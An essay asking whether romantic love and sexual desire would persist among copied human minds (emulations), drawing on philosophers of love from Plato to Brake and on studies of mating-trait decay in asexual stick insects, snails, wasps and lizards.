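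Enforcement threatens love more than inspection does, because it makes a partner reliable whatever they feel. Hanson expects emulations to agree to be placed occasionally in simulations they can't distinguish from reality. An emulation in an unusual situation would suspect a test and be especially loyal. If an attractive stranger invited a married emulation to run away, it might refuse only because its spouse could be watching. Such tests would be less useful against ordinary failures in a relationship, such as not listening or not bothering to help, because these happen in situations that don't look like tests.

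Emulations could also check on each other without giving up all their privacy. Hanson describes a "safe" in which two people put short-lived copies of themselves, and only a yes or no comes out. Inside, one copy could tell the other everything. A couple might use one to learn whether a worried wife would still trust her husband if she knew all that he knew. But the answer would cover only his feelings that day, and a partner deciding whether to give up a job wants to know whether the other will still love them in ten years.

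Human love has an advantage over a more convenient substitute because people in love can't simply decide to stop. This is a large part of why their love reassures their partners. Hanson's switch for sexual desire would do limited harm to a couple who trusted each other, but a similar switch for love would ruin it as a commitment unless both partners had to agree to use it.

Owners and managers would have reasons to want trustworthy workers too. Commenting on Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey pointed out that a human owner who checked on emulations once a day would leave ordinary workers alone for three or four years of their own time, which is a long time to rely on threats. He expected emulated managers to show their workers as much empathy as human managers do, for the same reasons.

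However, this is an argument for loyalty in general, and colleagues can trust each other without being in love. Hanson expects emulations to trust their clans of fellow copies more than people now trust their families or identical twins, and to rely on those clans for money and legal liability. A human who marries partly for security might, as an emulation, get that security from a few million copies of themselves. Frank's argument therefore supports attachment more than infatuation, and gives hardly any reason to expect sexual desire to last.

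### The first copies and their successors

The first emulations would inherit human capacities, and the people most worth copying would probably include many who were happily married, so the case for love's survival in the first generations doesn't depend on Frank being right. Caplan could still be right about some jobs, but love would become rare at this stage only if employers strongly preferred unromantic people, and the little evidence there is suggests they wouldn't.

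Hanson expects the age of emulations to last only a year or two of calendar time, and says he can predict little about what would follow. But an emulation running at a thousand times human speed would experience two thousand years in two calendar years. He also expects engineers eventually to have about a thousand useful tweaks to emulated minds. If one of them could weaken attachment without damaging anything else, the case for keeping love would depend on whether marriage makes people productive, since it would no longer be enough that productive people tend to be married.

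Employers could test whether romantic attachment affects work by making two copies of a happily married worker, weakening the attachment in one, and giving both the same job. At roughly a thousand times human speed, the copies would finish a year of work in about nine hours. If employers suspected that the harm from loneliness built up slowly, they could run the trial for fifty years of the copies' time and have the answer in less than three weeks.

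## Whether love is only a means or worth having for itself

An employer could learn whether love is useful at work by weakening the attachment in one of two copies of a worker and comparing their work. If love proved useless there, the worker might still have a reason to keep it, provided that love is worth having for its own sake. Philosophers have long debated whether it is.

Those who treat love as a means disagree about its purpose. For Plato it is immortality, for Schopenhauer it is the next generation, and for many people now it is the lover's own happiness. The difference matters for copied minds because copying offers another route to something like immortality and makes parents unnecessary, but does not make anyone happy.

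### Immortality by way of beauty

In Plato's *Symposium*, a group of guests give speeches praising love, and Socrates repeats what he says he learned from a wise woman called Diotima, whom Plato may have made up. She argues that people desire what they lack, and that they all want to have good things and so be happy. Nobody needs to ask why a person wants happiness. They also want to keep the good things forever. Mortals can't do that, and the closest they can come is to leave behind something new that resembles them. She concludes that love is a desire for "birth in beauty". Diotima thinks this explains why animals become almost ill with desire, and why they will then starve or fight to the death for their young.

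Diotima counts poems, laws and virtue as offspring too. People who are more creative in their souls than in their bodies produce them with a suitable companion. She thinks such companions have a closer bond than the parents of ordinary children, because what they raise together is more beautiful and lasts longer. Anyone who thinks of Homer, she says, would rather leave behind poems like his than human children. She even explains self-sacrifice by the desire to be remembered. In her view, Alcestis, who in Greek myth died in her husband's place, would not have done it if she hadn't expected people to remember her forever.

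Love for one person is a stage in the lover's education. A young man starts by loving one beautiful body, then sees that other bodies have the same beauty and comes to consider his passion for the first "a small thing". He moves on to beautiful minds, then to laws and sciences, and finally to beauty itself. He is to use the beauties of earth "as steps only".

Diotima's argument applies well to minds that can be copied. She says that even within one life a person lasts only by replacement, as hair, flesh, opinions and knowledge disappear and similar ones take their place. An emulation that saved a copy of itself every night would be doing the same thing. It would lose far less of itself than a parent who lives on through a child, and it would need no partner. If people have sex in order to live on, as Diotima holds, sexual desire would lose its purpose for these minds. But a mind with many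 backups might still have written nothing worth keeping, so it would have as much reason as before to love a companion who brought out its best ideas.

Alcestis is the weakest part of her case. The obvious explanation for Alcestis's death is that she wanted her husband to live, and someone who dies for a reputation hardly seems to love anybody. In *The Individual as an Object of Love in Plato* (1973), the classicist Gregory Vlastos objected more generally that Plato's lovers love a set of good qualities, never the whole person who has them.

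Diotima does have a good argument against the view of Aristophanes, one of the guests, that lovers are looking for their missing half. She replies that people will have their own diseased hands and feet cut off, so we don't love something just because it is part of us. Anyone who thinks love is worth having for itself has to explain what is good about an attachment beyond the fact that it is one's own.

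### Working for the species

In *Metaphysics of Sexual Love* (1844), Arthur Schopenhauer asks why love causes so much trouble. It drives people mad, breaks up families, interrupts statesmen at work and leads a few couples every year to kill themselves together. He answers that love is a serious matter because love affairs decide who will exist in the next generation. In his view, sexual desire in general ensures that there will be people, and love for one person determines what those people will be like.

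Schopenhauer thinks individuals reliably pursue only their own ends, so nature deceives them into making sacrifices for the species. A man in love believes that union with this woman will make him happier than anything else could, when he is really choosing a mother for a particular child. Schopenhauer compares him to an insect that takes great trouble to find exactly the right place to lay its eggs. The illusion disappears once it has served its purpose.

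He gives several pieces of evidence. Lovers care more about possession than about being loved. A man who can't have a woman takes no comfort from knowing that she loves him, and a man whose love is not returned will often settle for possession. People prefer youth and health, which matter for having children, and are drawn to features that balance their own, so short men like tall women. Two attractive young people whose minds suit each other perfectly may be friends and feel no desire, which he explains by saying that their child would turn out badly. Other couples fall in love despite disliking each other, and are miserable once they marry.

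Much of this is weak. Schopenhauer supports the point about possession with forced marriages and seductions, which show what some men will do for sex but are little evidence about love. Spouses tend to be similar in height, which counts against his claim that people prefer partners of contrasting height. He explains why some friends feel no desire for each other, and why some enemies do, by guessing at the quality of children they never had. Guesses of this kind could be made to fit any case.

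The idea of an illusion is harder to dismiss, because many people in love expect more happiness than they get. Schopenhauer thought that producing the next generation was a nobler aim than any lovers imagine they have, and that it justified all their suffering. If he was right, an emulation in love would have the suffering and the false hopes without producing a child to justify them.

However, the argument applies mainly to infatuation. A couple married for thirty years know what living together is like, and their attachment doesn't depend on expecting bliss. If they still want each other's company, it is hard to say what they are deceived about.

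### The alien's question

People have also argued that sexual desire is a distraction and that intelligent beings would do better without it. *Misunderstanding Sex* (Munkittrick, 2010) replies to an essay in which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described a futurist friend who wanted to blot out his own sexuality. The friend wanted to keep his passion and energy but direct them at other things. He pointed out how much of modern life is organized around sex, including marriage, dating, and the clothes, cars and phones that people buy to impress one another.

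Munkittrick mentions Goertzel's "asexual alien" thought experiment. In an experiment of that kind, we might imagine an intelligent species that has science, art and friendship but has never had sex. Its members watch humans spend years of their lives on attraction and ask what attraction is for. If it is only for reproduction, and most of the humans are using contraception, the aliens could reasonably conclude that humans are wasting their time.

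Munkittrick dismisses the alien as a "fictitious proxy" for Goertzel's own values, which seems right. Deaf aliens would be puzzled by concerts, but nobody would think less of music because of that. The thought experiment still has a more modest use: it makes humans give a reason that doesn't presuppose their own desires.

Munkittrick calls sex "fundamentally valuable" because it has become a way for people to bond, feel pleasure and alter their consciousness, whether or not they want children. If it is messy, he says, we should improve it. But bonding and altered consciousness are effects of sex, so he has shown that sex is a means to more ends than reproduction. A mind that could get all three in some other way could give up sex without losing anything on his list.

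Goertzel answered in the comments that he enjoyed sex and had no wish to take it from anyone. He wanted the option of switching off his sex drive for a while or reshaping it. He also thought it would be better if human motives were more modular, so that people could adjust one without disturbing the rest. Munkittrick, who had complained earlier that transhumanists divide human behavior into separate compartments, apologized for his harshness but still disagreed about modularity.

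Who is right about this affects how much people would lose by switching off desire. If desire were closely tied to affection, turning it off would damage something that most people value more than sex. The testosterone findings that Fisher and colleagues cite give Goertzel some support, since the hormone increased desire without increasing romantic passion or attachment. But removing desire is different from adding it, and partners may notice the removal more.

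### Whether admiration hides the harm

In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* (2008), a reader lists the damage done by love, as Schopenhauer did, and suggests that our culture's admiration for love may be a bias. The reader argues that people can cooperate and bring up children without love, so its benefits are hard to identify, while its harms are obvious: broken hearts, divorces, threats to leave, and demands that begin "if you really loved me". In the reader's view, people look away from these harms, but would treat them as urgent problems if they saw love clearly.

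The complaint was that people value love because they have false beliefs about what it is like. Another reader replied that valuing love can't be a bias because it isn't a belief, but this doesn't answer the complaint, since false beliefs can lead people to value something. A better reply is that a thing can be worth having for its own sake and still do more harm than it is worth, just as a great painting might not be worth a life. The harms on the list would count heavily for someone deciding whether to fall in love, but they don't show that love is only a means.

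The forum post *Is love a good idea?* questions love on more philosophical grounds. When its writer asks why something matters, the answer is always "because it makes me happy". Love seems to require people to stop asking and decide that a partner matters intrinsically. The writer would prefer a relationship in which two people enjoy each other's company, care about each other, and admit that they will probably grow apart. One commenter defends love as a source of happiness, saying that living with a girlfriend makes nearly every day better and that even just their breakfasts together, over a lifetime, would be a stupid thing to give up.

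This defense does not address the writer's main assumption. A chain of reasons has to stop somewhere, but the writer does not explain why it should stop only at one's own happiness. Someone who stops at "because she is in pain" is not reasoning any worse. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, including those of a happy marriage, while they floated in a tank. Many readers say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they want an actual person to love and be loved by, as well as happiness.

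### Great loves and ordinary marriages

The Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov answered Schopenhauer in *The Meaning of Love* (1892–94). He argued that if love existed for the sake of reproduction, it would be strongest where reproduction is greatest, but the reverse is true. Many simple organisms multiply without sex. Fish lay enormous numbers of eggs and show little attachment to their mates. Birds and mammals have fewer young and stronger attractions, while humans, who reproduce very slowly, have the most intense love.

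The usual explanation of human pair bonds accounts for this easily, since it predicts the strongest bonds where children take longest to raise.

Solovyov's comparison among humans works better. If nature used passion to bring particular children into the world, the most passionate couples should have the most remarkable ones. But great passions are often unrequited or end in early death, and most great men and women had parents whose marriages nobody thought worth recording. This is a serious problem for Schopenhauer's claim that the strength of a passion reflects the importance of the child, but not for the weaker claim that love, on average, helped human ancestors reproduce.

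Solovyov himself thinks that love overcomes egoism. In his view, egoists are right to believe that they matter enormously, but wrong to deny the same importance to everyone else. Most people will admit in the abstract that others matter as much as they do, but someone in love feels it about another person.

Solovyov could be taken to mean that love is useful for moral improvement, which would make it a means. But feeling that another person matters as much as oneself may be what love consists in, rather than something love produces, just as a melody consists in notes played in order. On that reading, love has whatever value there is in seeing another person properly.

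He thought that only love between a man and a woman could do this fully. He meant the passion, and considered the sexual act inessential. Friends of the same sex, he said, lack the differences that allow two people to complete each other, and parents and children aren't equals. The argument depends on a nineteenth-century idea of what men and women are like, and it would rule out same-sex couples. Without that idea, it is unclear why a friend couldn't matter just as much.

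### Two people in an empty universe

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the English philosopher G. E. Moore proposed testing whether something is good in itself by imagining it existing in complete isolation and asking whether its existence would still be good. Money fails this test because in an empty universe there is nothing to buy. Moore concluded that the greatest goods we know of are the enjoyment of beautiful things and the pleasures of human company, by which he mainly meant personal affection.

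Applied to love, the test compares two universes, each containing only two people, who can't have children and will both die tonight. In the first, they love each other. In the second, they are just as happy but feel nothing for each other. If the first universe is better, love has value apart from its effects and the happiness it involves. The first seems better to many people, but not to a strict hedonist, who thinks only happiness is good for its own sake.

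Moore held that personal affection is worth much more than the sum of its parts. It combines an emotion with an awareness of the other person's good qualities, and it is worth most when the person really has them. So a lover who is badly mistaken about the beloved has something less valuable, however strong the feeling.

Moore's own results show a weakness in the test. He listed lasciviousness next to cruelty among the great evils, and claimed that enjoying certain bodily states was bad in itself. Most readers today would attribute this to his upbringing. But if careful thought could mislead Moore about sexual pleasure, it could also mislead people about affection, which their culture praises as much as his disapproved of lust. Theories of idealized reflection address whether better-informed judges would agree about love.

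### Love's unloving origin

Yudkowsky's *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* argues against the idea that love's origin discredits it. The essay is a dialogue between someone who is amazed that anything as brutal as natural selection could produce love and someone who explains how it did. The second speaker explains that mothers love their children because the children share their genes, but also love adopted children because they act on the love itself and not on a calculation about genes. Real devotion, even to the point of dying for a friend, could be an advantage because people try to tell true friends from those who only want an ally, and someone with many true friends is formidable.

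Yudkowsky's main argument is that a complicated thing can't be explained by a cause that already contains it. If a loving creator had given humans the capacity for love, the creator's love would also need explaining, and so on until the chain reached something that did not love. He writes that love "must come of something that is not love". An unloving origin therefore can't count against human love in particular, because any love would have one.

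Schopenhauer says that the "real aim" of a romance is the child, though the lovers don't know it. He confuses a motive with its evolutionary function. Natural selection has no aims, so the only aims in a romance are the ones the lovers have.

In Yudkowsky's essay, the amazed speaker tries to show from first principles that beauty and altruism are important, since altruism "takes us outside ourselves". The other replies that this only appeals to slightly different human values, and that no argument would persuade a mind that had no values. The essay removes a reason for thinking less of love, but it doesn't give a creature that has never valued love a reason to start, and Yudkowsky believes that no such reason exists.

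### Sexual desire on its own

Most of these arguments support love more than sex. Diotima, Solovyov and Moore all rank affection above bodily desire, and Moore thinks lust is positively bad. Sexual desire needs a separate defense, and two American philosophers have offered one.

Alan Goldman, in *Plain Sex* (1977), criticizes philosophers for treating sex as a means to something else, such as children, love or communication. He defines sexual desire as a desire for contact with another person's body and for the pleasure it brings, whether or not it serves any further purpose. On this view, a mind without sexual desire would miss one kind of pleasure, perhaps a large one, but other pleasures could make up for the loss. Similarly, someone who lost the sense of taste would lose something good in itself, but their life could still go very well.

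In *Sexual Perversion* (1969), Thomas Nagel describes a man and a woman who notice each other across a bar. Each is aroused by the other, then senses that the other is aroused, and is aroused further by knowing that their own arousal excites the other. Desire of this kind consists partly in each person's awareness of the other's awareness. Few other pleasures have this structure, though making somebody laugh may come close. If Nagel is right, minds that lost sexual desire would lose a way of being aware of one another, and a stronger taste for food or music wouldn't replace it.

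What Goldman and Nagel describe isn't love, because strangers could have all of it. It has nothing to do with reproduction either, and two emulations in a virtual bar could have it too. The case for its final value is still weaker than the case for love's. Goldman gives it no more importance than other pleasures, and Nagel's analysis is more about what makes desire interesting than about what makes it good.

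### What lovers value

If love is worth having for itself, we should be able to say what is good about it, because copied minds might keep that part and lose the rest. Philosophers have proposed four main answers. A useful test case for all four is a pair of friends who have shared a house for forty years, nursed each other through illnesses, and never wanted to sleep together.

In *Love's Bond*, a chapter of *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick says that to be in love is to want to form a union, or "we", with a particular person, and to want that person to want it too. The two pool their well-being, so that when something bad happens to one it happens to both. They also give up some independence, since neither can decide alone where to live, and each acquires a new identity as part of the couple. Nozick has romantic couples in mind and thinks sexual intimacy helps them unite. But the two friends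 have pooled their lives in every way he lists, so they have formed a union without sex, even if that would be unusual among humans.

A common objection is that union leaves no room for generosity, because if your good is part of mine, I am looking after myself when I help you. Diotima's point about diseased limbs also applies. Two addicts who keep each other addicted may have formed a very close "we", so union alone can't be what is valuable.

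Harry Frankfurt avoids the problem about generosity by making concern the center of love. In *The Reasons of Love* (2004), he describes love as a disinterested concern for the good of a particular individual, whom no one else can replace. The lover takes on the beloved's interests as their own and can't simply decide to stop caring. His clearest example is parents' love for their small children. He thinks romantic relationships are a poor guide to love because they also involve infatuation and lust. The friends have everything he considers essential, and a world of copied minds without romance would have lost little if its inhabitants still cared about each other in this way.

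Frankfurt also questions whether love must be either a means or an end. Life would be empty without things to care about, so love is useful to the lover, but only if the lover cares about the beloved for the beloved's own sake. The benefits of love discussed in *Is love a good idea?* might therefore be impossible to get by pursuing them directly.

Frankfurt leaves out the wish to be together. We can have disinterested concern for someone who lives abroad and never writes. Romantic love usually includes a desire for closeness and a hope that the other person feels the same, and his theory gives no grounds for deciding whether these add anything valuable.

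David Velleman argues in *Love as a Moral Emotion* (1999) that love is a response to a person's worth. Following Kant, he thinks every person has a value that can't be compared or exchanged, because they can reason and care about things. We normally respect this value while keeping up our emotional defenses, but when we love someone, we see it so vividly that the defenses drop and we become vulnerable to them. On this view, love needn't include a desire for anything, even company, since people can love a relative they can't stand being with. Sexual desire isn't part of love either, and friends can love each other as fully as any couple.

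On Velleman's theory, the loss of all love seems serious, because people would still have immense worth and nobody would be moved by it, but the loss of romance seems much less serious. The theory's best-known difficulty is that everyone has this worth, yet people love only a few others. Velleman answers that we can see the worth only in some people, through their particular looks and behavior. Copying makes this difficulty worse, since a copy would look and behave like the original.

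In *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003), Niko Kolodny argues that to love someone is to value your relationship with them for its own sake, and to value them as the person you have it with. This explains why a man has reason to love his wife and not a stranger with the same virtues, since he shares a history only with his wife. The friends share forty years of history, so they have reason to love each other too. But Kolodny distinguishes between kinds of relationship, and the friends value a friendship. If romance disappeared, one kind of relationship would be lost, even if others survived.

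Kolodny's theory is the most likely to count the end of romance as a loss in itself, but it would do so only if romantic relationships deserve to be valued in a way that friendships don't. A shared history isn't enough to establish this, since jailers and prisoners also share a history.

### Is romance better than friendship?

None of the four theories makes sexual desire necessary for what is best in love, yet most people treat a romantic partner as more important than any friend. Elizabeth Brake argues in *Minimizing Marriage* (2012) that this is a prejudice. She calls it "amatonormativity", the assumption that everyone wants an exclusive romantic relationship and should put it ahead of other kinds. This assumption harms friends and single people. Governments give married couples immigration rights and tax benefits that they deny to friends who depend on each other just as much. People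 neglect old friends when they find a partner, and those who stay single are treated as if something had gone wrong. Brake thinks caring relationships in general are valuable, including romantic ones, but that romance has no special claim among them.

Brake would not be much troubled by a future in which copied minds had devoted friends but never fell in love, or at least not for the reason most people would be. Yudkowsky would disagree. In his 2009 essay *Interpersonal Entanglement*, he asks whether any part of human life is as complicated as romance. He was objecting to replacing human lovers with partners without minds, but his argument would apply equally to minds that gave up romance altogether.

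Yudkowsky says relationships are complex because they involve at least two brains, and brains are the most complicated things we deal with. We underestimate this complexity because we handle it without noticing. Love is potentially more complex than being kind to friends and family, negotiating with allies or outsmarting enemies, because it has aspects of all three. Sympathy also ties the two minds together, so that each winces when the other does. Losing love between beings who can feel would lower the "peak complexity" of the species. Yudkowsky worries that human life could collapse into something simple and sterile if it lost even one major value, so he is protective of all of them.

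It is not obvious that complexity is good, since a tax code is complex too. Yudkowsky is talking about complicated fun, which makes his case stronger, but he also traces much of the complexity of romance to conflicts between the reproductive interests of men and women. For example, a woman can be sure that a child is hers and a man can't, and she has to invest at least nine months in it. These conflicts have produced some things, such as jealousy and deceit, that few people would want to preserve for their intricacy. Yudkowsky himself suggests that small changes to both sexes could remove most of the needless frustration. Copying would end the conflicts, though emulations would inherit the feelings that came from them.

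Brake's example of friends who share a house for forty years also weakens Yudkowsky's comparison between love and "being nice to your friends". That phrase leaves out much of what a long friendship involves, including sympathy, negotiation and occasional strategy. Yudkowsky has no measure of complexity that would show romance is more complex than friendship. Copied minds might also develop relationships more intricate than either, such as those of an emulation that has to get along with six hundred copies of itself.

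A better argument for Yudkowsky's view uses Moore's idea that a whole can be worth more than its parts. In a good romance, the person you desire is also the person who knows you best, whose interests you have made your own, and who chose you. Having a devoted friend and a separate sexual partner isn't the same, just as a story and a tune don't make an opera. Romantic love would then be valuable in itself even if sexual desire alone were not especially valuable. This would also explain why people with excellent friendships still feel that something is missing.

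Brake could accept all this and reply that friendship is also a whole of its own, but people rarely see it at its best because they give their friends lower priority as soon as they find a partner. She would be right that this weakens any ranking based on experience. But if friendship and romance are both irreplaceable, losing romance would be a loss even in a world full of friends. The argument for this depends on the judgment that the combination is special, which people who have never wanted a romance may not share. Similarly, Yudkowsky hopes that men and women will stay interested in one another, but says he can't quite argue that this hope should be binding on someone who doesn't have it.

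## What happens to mating traits in animals that stop reproducing sexually

Copied minds could keep romantic love only if it survived the end of sexual reproduction. Some animals have already stopped reproducing sexually. In fewer than 1% of animal species, females produce young from unfertilized eggs, which biologists call parthenogenesis. Most of these lineages descend fairly recently from ancestors that mated, so the females inherit bodies and instincts for courtship but don't need a partner. Researchers can compare them with close relatives that still reproduce sexually to see which mating traits they have lost.

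### Two ways to lose a trait

A trait that no longer helps an animal reproduce can disappear in two ways. If keeping the trait has no disadvantage, it can disappear only by chance. Mutations damage the genes behind it, and selection doesn't remove them because they don't reduce the animal's reproduction. If the trait has a disadvantage, such as using energy or attracting predators, animals that lose it leave more offspring, and the loss spreads by selection. Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey (2022), in *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours*, call the second case reversed selection, to distinguish it from relaxed selection.

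A rough calculation shows how much faster a mating trait can disappear when losing it is beneficial than when the trait is harmless. Suppose a population of 10,000 asexual females breeds once a year, and one birth in a million carries a mutation that disables the trait. A new mutant then appears about once a century. If the trait is harmless, each mutant has a 1 in 10,000 chance that her descendants will eventually replace all others, so the trait lasts about a million years. If losing the trait raises reproductive success by 1%, that chance rises to about 1 in 50, and a successful mutant appears after about 5,000 years.

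Biologists can observe both processes in the same asexual species. Many asexual lineages occasionally produce a male by accident. He usually leaves no descendants, so selection can't act on how well he courts. Females do all the reproducing, so any disadvantage of a female's mating traits affects how many young she leaves.

Van der Kooi and Schwander (2014), in *On the fate of sexual traits under asexuality*, reviewed 93 asexual lineages, including snails and other molluscs, arachnids, millipedes, crustaceans and many insects. The males these lineages occasionally produced by accident were often largely or even fully functional. Females had lost mating traits quickly and in similar ways across lineages, especially the traits that attract and locate mates. Van der Kooi and Schwander conclude that harmless traits decay little or not at all, even over long periods, while traits that selection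 acts against decay extremely fast.

### Males that can still court

The most detailed case is *Timema*, a genus of stick insects in which several species have independently stopped reproducing sexually. *Neutral and selection-driven decay of sexual traits in asexual stick insects* (Schwander, Crespi and colleagues, 2013) compared five asexual lineages with their sexual relatives. Only 11 of the 5,000 insects collected were male, according to EarthSky's popular account of the study, *Asexual stick insects aren't so sexy anymore*. A male hatches when an egg accidentally loses an X chromosome, since females have two and males have one.

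In at least four of the five lineages, these few males courted normally, with leg kicks and antenna waving, and fertilized the eggs of females from related sexual species. They fathered fewer young than sexual males did, but hybrid eggs are often fragile, so this needn't mean anything was wrong with their sperm.

The asexual females did badly on every test. Sexual males showed no interest in their scent in a maze and were less eager to mate with them when they met. Since males might prefer their own species, the researchers also offered them sexual females from other species, some closely related and some not. The males still paid less attention to the asexual females. The asexual females were also more likely to resist a male. Their sperm-storage organs were misshapen, and when they did mate, genetic tests found no trace of a father in their young.

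Schwander and colleagues infer that selection removed these female traits, because even recently formed lineages had lost them. Chance mutation would have left the traits nearly intact in such young lineages. *Repeated Evolution of Asexuality Involves Convergent Gene Expression Changes*, a study of gene activity in *Timema*, also reports that the decay is as extensive in very young lineages as in old ones.

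However, this argument is based on speed and doesn't identify the harm. A female's scent may attract predators, but mating itself seems to do her little harm. *On the Repeated Evolution of Parthenogenesis in Stick Insects*, a review by Schwander, Soldini and colleagues, describes experiments on several species in which mating did females little or no harm. In some species, females that mate lay more eggs, or more of their eggs hatch.

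There are other possible explanations for the good condition of the males. The genes behind courtship may have another function in females, in which case selection would preserve them for that reason. Or the males may occasionally father young, in which case selection would still have some effect on how they court. Freitas, Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence for cryptic sex in parthenogenetic stick insects of the genus Timema*, searched for genetic traces of sex in eight populations of supposedly asexual *Timema*. They found strong evidence of it in two, most likely because of rare males.

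Harmless traits decay so slowly that the damage may appear in the genes long before it appears in the animal. *Decay of Sexual Trait Genes in an Asexual Parasitoid Wasp* (2016) compares the genomes of a sexual and an asexual lineage of one wasp species. Sixteen genes had harmful variants in the asexual lineage only. Judging by where other insects use these genes, 15 are active in male reproductive tissue and only one in the female's sperm-storage organ, although that organ is heavily degraded. Males could therefore keep courting competently for a long time while the genes used in male reproduction slowly decay. In females, a few mutations may have been enough to degrade the organ, because selection would spread each one.

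### Females that still mate

Some asexual females have kept most of their mating behavior. The New Zealand stick insect *Clitarchus hookeri* has some populations with both sexes and others with only females. Nakano, Morgan-Richards and colleagues (2019), in *Parthenogenetic Females of the Stick Insect Clitarchus hookeri Maintain Sexual Traits*, put a male in a tank with two virgin females, one from each kind of population, and watched them for four hours. In 42 trials, males chose the asexual female 28 times. The asexual females accepted them and behaved during mating just as sexual females did. The males may have been responding to weight, since asexual females are lighter on average and males chose the lighter female in 27 trials. Unlike male *Timema*, they did not avoid the asexual females.

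Mating has nevertheless lost most of its function for these females. When they mate, only about 5% of their young come from fertilized eggs. Nakano and colleagues suggest that the lineage, which is probably less than 40,000 years old, may not have had time to lose its mating behavior. That can't be the whole explanation if young *Timema* lineages lost theirs. The behavior may also persist because it takes little energy. The scent of *C. hookeri* consists mostly of compounds also found in the plants it eats, so females may be reusing compounds from their food. Selection against such a signal would be weak.

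An animal can also keep mating but stop being choosy. Stork, Jalinsky and Neiman (2022), in *Evidence for stronger discrimination between conspecific and heterospecific mating partners*, studied a freshwater snail that has both sexual and asexual females. They put each female in a dish for three hours with one male of her own species and one male of a related species that could not father her offspring. They counted a mating when one snail mounted another for at least 15 seconds. Some recordings failed, leaving results for 27 sexual and 20 asexual females.

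Both kinds of female mated about equally often. Sexual females spent a median of 243 seconds with the male of their own species and 23 seconds with the other male. For asexual females the medians were 31 and 63 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that the asexual females had lost their preference, but the evidence is weak. When Stork and colleagues directly compared how strong the preference was in the two kinds of female, they found a significant difference in how often the females mated with each male, but not in how long. All the sexual females descended from one female and all the asexual females from another, so the difference might be due to ancestry rather than to how the females reproduce.

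If the result holds up, it suggests that romantic attraction may be more easily lost than sexual desire. Fisher's theory separates a general desire for sex from attraction to one preferred partner, and these snails seem to have lost the preference while continuing to mate. Telling one species from another is very different from falling in love, but both involve being selective about partners.

Other animals have stopped responding to mates but kept the senses they used to detect them. Rayner and colleagues describe an asexual bush cricket whose females can still hear the song of males from a closely related species but hardly approach it. The females probably use their hearing for other things, such as detecting danger. Rayner and colleagues also cite laboratory lines of all-female fruit flies, whose willingness to mate fell quickly, though more in some lines than in others.

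### When losing sex pays

Animals can also lose sexual function because the loss itself is temporarily advantageous. *Intragenomic conflict in populations infected by Parthenogenesis Inducing Wolbachia* (Stouthamer, Russell and colleagues, 2010) models how this could happen in certain wasps, whose fertilized eggs become daughters and unfertilized eggs become sons. *Wolbachia* is a bacterium that passes from mothers to their young inside the egg, so sons cannot pass it on. Some strains double the chromosomes of unfertilized eggs, which then develop into daughters.

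At first, infected females still mate. But as the infection spreads, males become scarce, and mothers of sons have more grandchildren because each son can find many mates. An uninfected female who doesn't fertilize her eggs has only sons, so mutations that prevent fertilization spread while the population is still reproducing sexually. Eventually so few females fertilize their eggs that sons are no longer an advantage. By then most males carry the mutation, so some daughters of the females who still mate inherit it from both parents and can't fertilize their own eggs. In the model, the mutation keeps spreading until no female can reproduce sexually.

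In *Losing the desire*, a commentary on the model, King and Hurst (2010) think it may help explain why most species with such bacteria are entirely asexual. To replace males completely by itself, the bacterium would have to reach nearly every daughter and convert nearly every unfertilized egg, which sounds difficult. If "virginity" mutations also spread, the bacterium doesn't have to replace males by itself. King and Hurst expect selection to then remove other mating traits that reduce fitness, one after another. But they say nobody can yet work out how much of the observed loss is due to selection and how much to the accumulation of mutations.

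Animals may also lose sexual function as a side effect of getting better at reproducing without sex. Liegeois, Sartori and Schwander (2020), in *Extremely Widespread Parthenogenesis and a Trade-Off Between Alternative Forms of Reproduction*, collected records on 136 species of mayfly. Where unfertilized eggs hatched more successfully, fertilized eggs tended to hatch less successfully. A similar trade-off could explain why *C. hookeri* lost most of its ability to fertilize eggs so soon. Sperm may have no chance to fertilize an egg that starts developing efficiently on its own.

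These cases complicate any forecast based only on a trait's disadvantages. The change to copying could favor people without partners for reasons unrelated to their work, such as a greater willingness to be scanned. An edit that made emulations calmer or more focused might also unintentionally weaken their attachments.

### Mating behavior with another use

Some mating behavior survives because it does something besides fertilizing eggs. Several species of whiptail lizard are all female, and each daughter is genetically identical to her mother, so they are closer to reproduction by copying than most animals. *Speciation by hybridization*, a review of these lizards, explains that the cells that become eggs start with an extra set of chromosomes, so the finished egg has the mother's full set instead of half.

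Whiptail lizards in all-female species still court and mount one another. The biologist David Crews and his colleagues studied this behavior in captive lizards from around 1980. A lizard tends to take the female role before she ovulates and the male role afterwards, as her hormones change, so two lizards can swap roles over a season. No sperm is involved, but the mounting makes ovulation and egg laying more likely. In related species with males, courtship stimulates females in the same way.

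Other herpetologists suspected that caging the lizards together caused the mounting, which is much harder to observe in the wild. If mounting does matter in the wild, it is the best animal parallel to Frank's argument about love as a commitment. Romantic love could similarly outlast its role in raising children if it still made partners trustworthy. The parallel doesn't show whether love would be useful to an emulation.

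Behavior may also persist because it is hard to remove without damaging something else. On several Hawaiian islands, a parasitic fly finds male field crickets by their song and leaves its young on them. Mutations that silence the wings have spread among the crickets, but Rayner and colleagues report that silent males still make the singing movements, which take a lot of energy. They found that in some populations, the males did so just as much after about 50 generations. The nerve circuits that drive the wings are closely connected with circuits for other behavior, so a mutation that stopped the movements could do serious harm. Rayner and colleagues think that behavior often outlasts the body parts it uses, though nobody has tested this systematically across species.

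### From insects to emulations

Exact copying would prevent the slow decay of harmless traits in emulations, but luck could still influence which minds got copied. If copying were a pure lottery in a population of fixed size, all minds would eventually descend from a single original. If 1% of the minds lacked any interest in romance at the start, there would be a 1% chance that everyone would eventually lack it. Reaching that point would take about as many rounds of copying as there were minds, which is a very long time for a population of billions.

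If love were a disadvantage, however, it could disappear much faster than any insect mating trait. A stick insect lineage has to wait for a helpful mutation, and most such mutations are lost by chance. An engineer who knew how to weaken attachment could do so in an afternoon, and an employer could then make a million copies of the edited mind. The 5,000-year wait in the earlier calculation would shrink to the time it took to discover the edit. If engineers understood brains poorly, as Hanson expects, that would give love some protection, just as the cricket's tangled nerve circuits help preserve its silent song.

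So the burden a trait imposes matters even more for emulations than for insects. Male *Timema* can still court, although their lineages hardly need them, because selection has rarely acted on the males. Their case gives little reassurance about emulations. Emulations compete for every copy, so both sexes are more like the female insects in this respect.

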